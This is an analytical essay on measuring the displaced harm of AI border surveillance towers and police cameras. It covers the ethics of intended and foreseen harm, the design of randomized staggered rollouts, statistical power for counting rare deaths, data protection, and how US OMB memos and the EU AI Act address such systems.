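Many philosophers distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example, in which a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. People who accept the doctrine think the terror bomber's act is harder to justify, even if both kill the same number of civilians.

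Some critics of border policy think it is closer to terror bombing than officials admit. Plath argues in *From Threat to Promise* that deaths in the Arizona desert are "the very fuel of deterrence" rather than a side effect, since the danger is supposed to keep people away. This argument has some merit, since the 1994 planners foresaw mortal danger on the routes they were pushing people towards.

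Officials can want a route to be hard without wanting people to die on it. If they thought the mountains would stop people from trying, as they told GAO, that is some evidence that they didn't intend deaths at the start. It doesn't excuse their decisions in later years, because by 1997 they knew that people were taking the mountain routes, and by 2006 GAO had published the rise in deaths. An agency that adds towers today can't claim that it couldn't foresee a shift towards dangerous ground.

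An official might openly defend the danger as a deterrent that saves lives by keeping most people at home. Gerver and colleagues point out that harm used as a means needs far more benefit to justify it, if it can be justified at all. The official would have to show how many people the danger had kept away and how many it had killed. Calling the deaths an unwanted side effect doesn't remove the need for a count, just as a tactical bomber still has to ask whether the target is worth the civilians' lives and whether another plan would kill fewer of them. Both defences depend on an estimate of deaths that no agency has produced.

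### Whose harm counts

An evaluator who adds up total harm has to decide whether a migrant's death counts as much as a resident's, and whether a trafficker's counts at all. Written out, the decision is a set of weights:

weighted change in harm = the sum over groups of (weight of the group × change in its harm)

In the invented valley, the tower raised expected deaths among migrants by 3.5 a year. Suppose it also prevents one death a year among residents and officers, for instance by reducing car chases. If every life has a weight of 1, the tower causes a net loss of 2.5 lives a year. If a migrant's life has a weight of 0.2 and the other weights stay at 1, the tower produces a net gain of 0.3 weighted lives a year. An official who thinks the tower is worthwhile on these grounds must therefore value a migrant's life at less than about 0.29 of a resident's or officer's. Few officials would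 want to say that in public, which is one reason to make them write the weights down.

Some discount on harm to outsiders is easier to defend. Gerver and colleagues accept that citizens may to some extent put their own basic interests ahead of outsiders', much as a person may put their own life first. They give the example of New Zealand, which turned people away during the Covid-19 pandemic even though some would have been safer there. But a state needs a stronger justification for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Citizens may spend their health budget at home while people die abroad, but it doesn't follow that they may cause deaths at the border for a similar gain. If we accept both points, a migrant who dies on a detour the state foresaw should perhaps count for somewhat less than a citizen, but not for only a fifth as much.

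The choice matters in the other cases too. In Mexico, more than 85% of the violence was between traffickers. If the extra killings followed the same pattern, excluding traffickers would reduce Dell's 33 extra killings per 100,000 residents to about five. That is still a lot, but a government could more plausibly claim that weakening a cartel was worth it. In Bogotá, the answer depended on how many thefts were treated as equal to one homicide. A police chief who counts only crime victims will rate a crackdown more highly than one who also counts residents' fear and officers' injuries.

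Voters seem to care more about migrants than their general views on immigration suggest. Gerver and colleagues showed 7,619 people in Britain and the United States short descriptions of invented migrants, randomly varying why the migrants had come and what happened to them. Respondents thought excluding migrants was less reasonable when it did more harm, and when the migrants were fleeing persecution, extreme poverty or illness rather than seeking better opportunities. Most of these results held even among respondents who thought there were too many immigrants.

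When the migrants had been forced to leave home, respondents were more willing to support enforcement that ended in death from natural hazards than enforcement in which the government killed them directly. Yet Gerver and colleagues thought this distinction was weakest for forced migrants. Survey approval doesn't settle what is right, but the finding may help explain why deaths from thirst cause less outrage than shootings would.

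### Slow, noisy figures and the temptation to manage them

The practical objections are in some ways stronger than the moral ones. Deaths are rare enough that chance can hide a tower's effect. If the medical examiner in Tucson receives an average of about 150 sets of remains a year, the yearly total will typically differ from that average by about 12 through chance alone. A tower that caused or prevented five deaths a year would have an effect too small to detect in that total. Wars, wages and asylum rules also change the number of people crossing by far more than any tower does.

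This is a good reason not to grade a station commander or a manufacturer on last year's deaths, but an agency should still evaluate the programme as a whole. CBP plans to keep adding towers until 2034, so there is time to learn from the first ones if somebody compares them with places that don't yet have one. A noisy estimate of deaths is still more useful than a precise figure for something else. If the evidence can't rule out serious harm, a decision-maker should know that before ordering more towers.

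Officials whose careers depend on a figure may manipulate it. In 1996 the Justice Department's inspector general began to investigate claims by members of the Border Patrol's union that managers had manipulated procedures and data to make Operation Gatekeeper look successful. The inspector general's staff told GAO that their report would not confirm pervasive falsification. Arrests were the immigration service's main measure of results at the time, so an agency judged by enforcement counts rather than outcomes can still be suspected of manipulating its figures.

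Figures can also mislead when nobody cheats. After the El Paso operation began, inspectors at the city's official crossings recorded more false documents, and the study for the Commission on Immigration Reform suggested that they had simply started to look more closely. Officials in Washington disagreed, arguing that heavier traffic would have made the checks less thorough.

Officials can undercount harm. They can't easily invent a burglary victim or a body, but they can search less, draw the boundary more tightly or decide that someone else should count a death. The Border Patrol's narrow definition of a migrant death leaves out some deaths even when everyone acts in good faith. The obvious protection is to have people outside the agency count the harm. Medical examiners and insurers already do some of this, and neither gains much from making a surveillance tower or a car tracker look effective.

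### What detection rates are still good for

Detection rates remain the right measure for the machine itself. Engineers can run two versions of the software on the same recordings to see whether the new one mistakes cows for people less often. A buyer can require a tower to detect a certain share of the people who walk past it in a test before paying for it. A sudden drop in alerts from one camera may mean its lens is dirty, and a maintenance crew needs to know that the same day.

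Errors also need close attention. The test with actors in Chelmsford found missed faces and uneven accuracy that crime figures would not have shown. Police would need such tests even if crime had halved, because wrongful stops harm people whether or not the cameras reduce crime.

Detection rates also help explain outcomes. If deaths on a stretch of border stay the same after a surveillance tower goes up, an evaluator will want to know whether the tower was working, how many people it detected and whether agents responded. A tower that was broken for half the year needs repair, while one that worked but that people walked around may be in the wrong place or not worth having.

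## How to measure where the harm goes

An agency that wants to know whether its towers reduce harm has to plan the evaluation before it builds them, because it can't go back and count people on a route that nobody was watching. In an invented example, a border agency plans 60 autonomous towers, ten in each of six regions where about 100 people in total die crossing each year. With small changes, the same evaluation plan would suit a network of police cameras.

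### Before the first tower

The agency should first set the system boundary to cover the routes people could switch to, including official crossing points and the sea, even where these lie outside its own sectors. Measurement should begin before construction, because smugglers will notice the builders, and continue for several years after the final tower starts working. The harms measured should include deaths, injuries and crimes, whether they affect migrants, residents or agents.

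Next, analysts forecast where people will go. They can adapt Dell's road model from Mexico to account for the distance, effort and money each route requires of a walker. For example, if 5,000 people a year walk up a canyon where the risk of death is 0.2%, about ten of them die. A ridge 15 miles away has a 1% risk of death. The analysts expect the towers to drive half of the 5,000 out of the canyon. If 1,500 take the ridge and 1,000 give up, expected deaths double to 20. If 300 take the ridge and 2,200 give up, expected deaths fall to eight. Expected deaths rise only if more than 500 people take the ridge.

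The analysts should give this forecast to someone outside the agency before the first tower is switched on, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the results. The Bogotá researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance and registered their experiment in a public trial registry.

Next come the indicators. No single one is enough, because each can mislead in its own way.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
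|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Medical examiners and coroners | Searchers find some bodies years later, or never |
| Injuries | Hospitals and ambulance crews | Injured people may avoid hospital for fear of arrest |
| Distress calls | Emergency call centres, Border Patrol | Calls rise with phone coverage, and some callers want to surrender |
| Rescues | Border Patrol, volunteers | They rise with danger, but also with better rescue work |
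| People on nearby routes | Whoever runs the sensors, trail cameras or water stations | Counters cover only the routes that somebody chose to watch |
| Crime | Local police | Victims without legal status may not report it |

The agency's agents shouldn't receive live alerts from the counters on the ridge. If they did, they would go there, people would move again, and the counters would become part of the enforcement whose effects they were supposed to measure. If someone is in visible distress, however, their position should go straight to a rescue team.

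The agency then records a baseline for every indicator, using the same definitions and search effort it will use afterwards. In the US, GAO judged it too soon to tell whether the Border Patrol's new application for recording deaths and rescues would affect the figures that CBP reports to Congress. An evaluator who compared a baseline from the old system with results from the new one could mistake a change in record-keeping for an effect of the towers, but could check the figures against the medical examiner's records.

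### Drawing lots for the order

An agency can rarely build 60 towers at once, so it can draw lots to decide which two regions get them in the second year, which two in the third and which two in the fourth. Researchers call this a staggered rollout. The regions still waiting show roughly what would have happened without towers, and every region gets its towers in the end. Without a lottery, the agency would probably build first where crossings were rising, and the towers would seem to cause deaths that would have happened anyway.

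Having more regions makes it easier to tell a real effect from luck. There are 90 ways to sort six regions into three ordered pairs. Analysts can use randomization inference, as the Bogotá researchers did, to calculate the effect that each of the 90 orders would have appeared to show. If the towers had no effect, the real order would have only a 1 in 90 chance of showing the largest effect. Taking three regions one at a time allows only six orders, so the real order would show the largest effect by luck one time in six.

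As with the control streets in Bogotá, the waiting regions are a fair comparison only if the towers don't affect them. Suppose towers cut deaths in one valley from ten a year to six, but people move to the next valley, which has no towers yet, and deaths there rise from ten to 16. An analyst who uses the second valley as the comparison will conclude that the towers prevented ten deaths a year, because every extra death there adds to the towers' estimated benefit. Total deaths actually rose from 20 to 22.

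Each region in the lottery should therefore be wide enough to contain most detours, and analysts should count deaths across the whole region. Some people may still detour into neighbouring regions, so analysts can check for this with distance rings like Bogotá's and rely on more distant regions for the comparison. The comparison can also make the towers look less effective than they are, if news of them persuades people everywhere to stay at home. Blattman and colleagues faced the same limit, and noted that measuring citywide effects would take a trial that randomised whole cities. The border equivalent would be a trial across several distant borders, which no government could run alone.

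A region that already has towers can also be a bad comparison. Suppose deaths in region A rise from 10 to 12 in the first year after its towers go up, then to 16 in the second as more smugglers find the detour. Region B gets its towers a year after A, and its deaths rise from 10 to 12 that year. Because deaths rose by two in B and by four in A, an analyst who compares them will wrongly conclude that B's towers saved two lives. Analysts should compare each region only with regions that have no towers yet. No such regions remain in the fourth year, so the agency learns most from the earlier years and shouldn't rush through them.

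### How many deaths it takes to see a change

If deaths occur independently, a yearly count of *D* typically varies by about the square root of *D* through chance alone. To detect a rise reliably, researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The rise then has to be about 2.8 times as large as the typical chance difference between the two counts. With equal periods before and after, that gives

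*D* = 7.84 × (2 + *r*) / *r*²

where *D* is the number of deaths in the period before and *r* is the rise as a fraction. The number 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

| Rise in deaths | Deaths needed before | Length of each period at 100 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | about 9 months |
| 44% | about 100 | 1 year |
| 30% | 200 | 2 years |
| 20% | about 430 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | about 1,650 | 16 years |

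With 100 deaths a year, comparing one year before with one year after can reliably detect only a rise of about 44% or more. If the towers caused a 20% rise, or 20 more deaths a year, that comparison would miss it nearly three times out of four.

In practice the problem is worse, because deaths don't vary by chance alone. Arizona's count rose from 124 sets of remains to 206 in 2020. Chance alone would produce a jump that large less than once in 100,000 tries, so something real must have changed that year. If the variance of real counts is three times what the simple formula assumes, researchers need about 1,300 deaths in each period to detect a 20% rise.

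A comparison area protects against such changes, but deaths there also vary by chance. With 100 deaths a year in the tower area and 100 in the comparison area, a study of one year before and one year after can reliably detect only a rise of about 70% or more.

### Getting more from the data

Researchers can reach the 430 deaths needed in a single year by pooling four separate border corridors with 110 deaths a year each. But pooling gives an average, and towers might reduce deaths in one corridor and increase them in another. Analysts should therefore say beforehand which kinds of corridor they expect to differ, such as those with and without a dangerous detour.

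Longer periods also help. Medical examiners in some places have records going back decades, and with a very long baseline, researchers need data on only about half as many deaths after the towers go up. But other conditions change more over a longer period. Arizona's records go back to 1990, and the average since then would be a poor guide to what to expect now.

Proxies that accumulate faster give larger counts, which makes smaller changes detectable. If people in trouble make 2,000 emergency calls a year, the formula gives a smallest detectable rise of about 9% in one year. Calls are a better proxy than rescues because people call before agents act, so good rescue work doesn't directly raise the count. Analysts would have to check in past data that deaths rose when calls did. They would also have to keep monitoring phone coverage, because a failed phone mast can reduce calls even if the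 region is no safer.

For rare deaths, modelled risk is probably the most useful remedy. Researchers estimate the risk per person on each route from many years of data, then count how many people use each route after the towers go up. In the canyon example, a rise from 10 deaths to 20 in one year falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test. But a working counter would show 1,500 people on a ridge that used to be empty. Multiplying the number of people on each route by its risk gives 15 expected deaths on the ridge and five in the canyon.

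The risk estimate is the weak point of this calculation. If the true risk on the ridge is between 0.5% and 2%, expected deaths in the two places total between 12.5 and 35, which is more than the original ten. With a wider range, we might not be able to tell whether deaths rose or fell. The risk may also change as people move there, because they may be less fit than those who used the ridge before, and a busier route may attract more rescuers. Modelled risk should therefore guide early decisions, and the slower count of actual deaths should correct it.

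### Agreeing in advance when to stop

As results arrive, the analysts compare them with the forecast. If 2,500 fewer people use the canyon and about 1,500 appear on the ridge, the forecast of displacement was right. If few appear on the ridge, many people may have given up, or they may have found a route that nobody forecast. Surveys of people sent back across the border could help show which happened, as could a rise in arrests or false papers elsewhere. Until the analysts have checked, the agency shouldn't count the missing people as deterred.

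The agency should also decide in advance what result would make it pause or move the towers. Otherwise, officials who have already spent the money will decide what counts as a bad result after seeing the results. A rule that required a statistically significant rise in deaths would miss most 20% increases. The agency could instead pause new construction whenever deaths in the six regions exceed the previous year's by 20 or more. If the towers had no effect, chance alone would trigger a pause about one year in 12. A true rise of 20% would trigger it about half the time, and a rise of 44% more than nine times in ten.

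It makes sense to accept some false alarms, because a false alarm means a few months' delay and a review, while a missed rise means more deaths. The agency can add a trigger based on the forecast, such as more than 500 people a year on the ridge, which would trip much sooner than one based on deaths. Instead of taking the towers down in response, the agency could move some of them, or put rescue beacons and crews on the ridge, and then see whether the risk there fell. The rule should also state which results would justify building faster, since towers that reduce total harm deserve the money.

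### Who counts, and who can see the data

Some of the evidence is already outside the border agency. Medical examiners have the bodies, county emergency centres have the calls, and consulates hear from families of the missing. The Border Patrol has the records from sensors and from most rescues. According to GAO, some sectors have applications that show agents unresolved 911 calls on a live map, as well as deaths that the official count leaves out because they were outside the "target zone". Three sectors were using these applications in April 2026, and a fourth was testing a new version. So in some places the agency has broader information than it reports to Congress.

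An outside evaluator needs the agency's cooperation, because only the agency can put a lottery's assignments into practice. In Bogotá, the city's secretary of security helped conceive the experiment, and the police supplied the crime records and patrol positions. A research organisation and a university centre coordinated the work, with money from several funders besides the government. The researchers surveyed about 24,000 residents to check whether extra patrols had changed people's willingness to report crime, which would have distorted the police figures. At the border, the equivalent of this survey would be search teams, independent of the agency, that walk the same sample of ground every month whether or not anyone reports a body.

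Auditors can't replace such an evaluator. GAO has reviewed DHS's border metrics since 2019, and six of its eight recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO can criticise DHS for not doing an evaluation, but it can't make DHS build towers in random order.

The data can also cause harm. A map of the routes people take to avoid towers also shows where to put the next tower. Logs of water stations show where aid reaches people, and emergency calls give the position of someone who may be hiding. If agents used these records to make arrests, people might stop calling for help or using the water stations. Some would die, and evaluators would lose their indicators and might mistake the drop in calls for good news. The Border Patrol's new application keeps death and rescue records in the same tool as sensor activations, which makes both evaluation and this kind of reuse easier.

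A promise from the agency isn't enough protection, because the next director can break it. An outside body should keep the exact locations and release only totals for large areas, after a delay. The law should bar the use of the data for arrests or for placing equipment. Aid groups should be free to refuse, and the evaluators should delete coordinates they no longer need. Blurred data makes results harder for other researchers to check, so the body that holds the records could let approved researchers work with them on its own computers.

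The forecast is just as sensitive, because an agency that knows where people will go can either put rescue crews there or close that route as well. The evaluator should therefore show the agency only enough to agree on the stopping rule, and keep the detailed model private.

### What US rules require

The main federal rules on government AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' memos to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics. The current memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced the Biden memo in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or safely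 stop using it.

The memo counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or safety. It presumes that uses such as crime forecasting, biometric identification and the tracking of individuals by law enforcement are high-impact. It leaves out systems used as components of national security systems.

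Border towers seem to belong on that list, but DHS may not agree. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that, under the 2024 memo, the department decided that a CBP system for telling people, animals and vehicles apart at the border did not affect rights, because an agent reviews its output before deciding. The 2025 memo says AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but it keeps the "principal basis" test, and an agency can still decide that a system on the presumed list does not meet it. If DHS applied its old reasoning, the towers would need no impact assessment.

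Even a tower classed as high-impact would not have to be tested for displaced harm. Its impact assessment must state the expected benefit, support it with metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare it with existing methods. The assessment must also cover data quality, costs, and potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Safety helps decide whether a system is high-impact, but it isn't on the list of impacts to document. An assessor may include deaths among people who detour to avoid the tower, but doesn't have to.

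OMB also requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems after deployment for adverse effects on the AI's performance and security, unforeseen circumstances, and changes in the context of use. A sudden shift in routes to another valley could count as a change of context. But the memo's list of risk factors describes evasion as tricking the AI into misclassifying an input, which doesn't cover a man who avoids a tower by walking around it.

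The independent reviewer must be someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them and, where possible, people can opt out. This exemption is awkward for towers, because a pilot is the best time to run a lottery, and people can opt out of being watched only by taking another route.

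DHS has applied the memo unevenly. Its September 2025 directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting*, calls for impact assessments of systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 high-impact law enforcement uses in the department's 2025 inventory. Many entries lacked details of their safeguards at the 3 April 2026 deadline.

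DHS filled in most of them in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which reports more than 50 high-impact uses. In the same update, CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and removed the tool's published risk information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its number-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the reader's safeguard entries. Both changes fit the memo's categories, but they left less public information about the two systems.

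### What EU rules require

Most of the relevant duties under the European Union's AI Act don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk fields. The affected fields include migration and biometrics, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

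If a public authority's system was on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the authority and the provider have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. A model qualifies if its first unit went on sale or into service before the cutoff, so a border force could buy 100 more towers of an existing model in 2028 and still have two years before the rules applied to them. An evaluation would be most useful during those two years.

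When the duties take effect, they will cover the systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, which should include towers. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that view. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the duties also cover foreign suppliers that sell in the EU. Annex III includes software that assesses a person's risk of offending but, unlike the American memo, doesn't name software that forecasts where crimes will happen.

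Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what they will do if that harm occurs. This comes closer to covering displaced harm than anything in the American memo. A person who takes a deadlier route because of a tower is affected by its use, so a careful assessor would include them. But the Act doesn't mention people who change their behaviour, and an assessor could reasonably read "affected" as meaning people the system detects. The assessment is also a forecast, and Article 27 requires public bodies to update it if the facts in it change, but not to compare it with what happened.

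Article 72 puts the duty to monitor mainly on the provider, which must collect data to check that its system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and robustness. A tower that people avoid could meet all of these requirements. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data for this monitoring, and systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a non-public part of the EU database. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes.

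The 2026 law does strengthen one form of outside scrutiny. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, for documents they need, and the authority must get them from the provider or the user if necessary. An ombudsman could obtain a tower's assessment this way and ask why it left out the next valley, but this would not produce the missing counts.

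### Proposals for judging AI in use

Recent proposals come closer to measuring outcomes. A Just Security article argued in early 2025 that the American test looks too narrowly at an AI system's output and should consider the whole operation it serves, since the purpose of a border detection system is to set off a pursuit and an arrest. That argument raises the question of what happens to people who avoid the pursuit, though the article doesn't go that far. In its advice on buying AI, OMB encourages agencies to test products in real-world conditions and monitor their effectiveness after purchase. The new EU law lets more kinds of high-risk AI be tested in real-world conditions before sale. Both improve on laboratory scores, but a real-world test of a tower usually means sending people past it in bad weather, and the test ends once the tower has detected or missed them.

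Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that every downgrade of a high-impact system should come with a written justification. That would help outsiders see which systems had escaped assessment, but the assessments would still leave out displaced harm.

The United States and the EU could both close this gap without a new law. OMB could add a question to its impact assessment about who is likely to change their behaviour because of the system, where they will go and what risks they will face there. It could also make the pilot exemption for enforcement systems conditional on counting people and harm on the most likely alternative routes. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers and authorities to record where people went after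 a deployment and compare this with the rights assessment's predictions.
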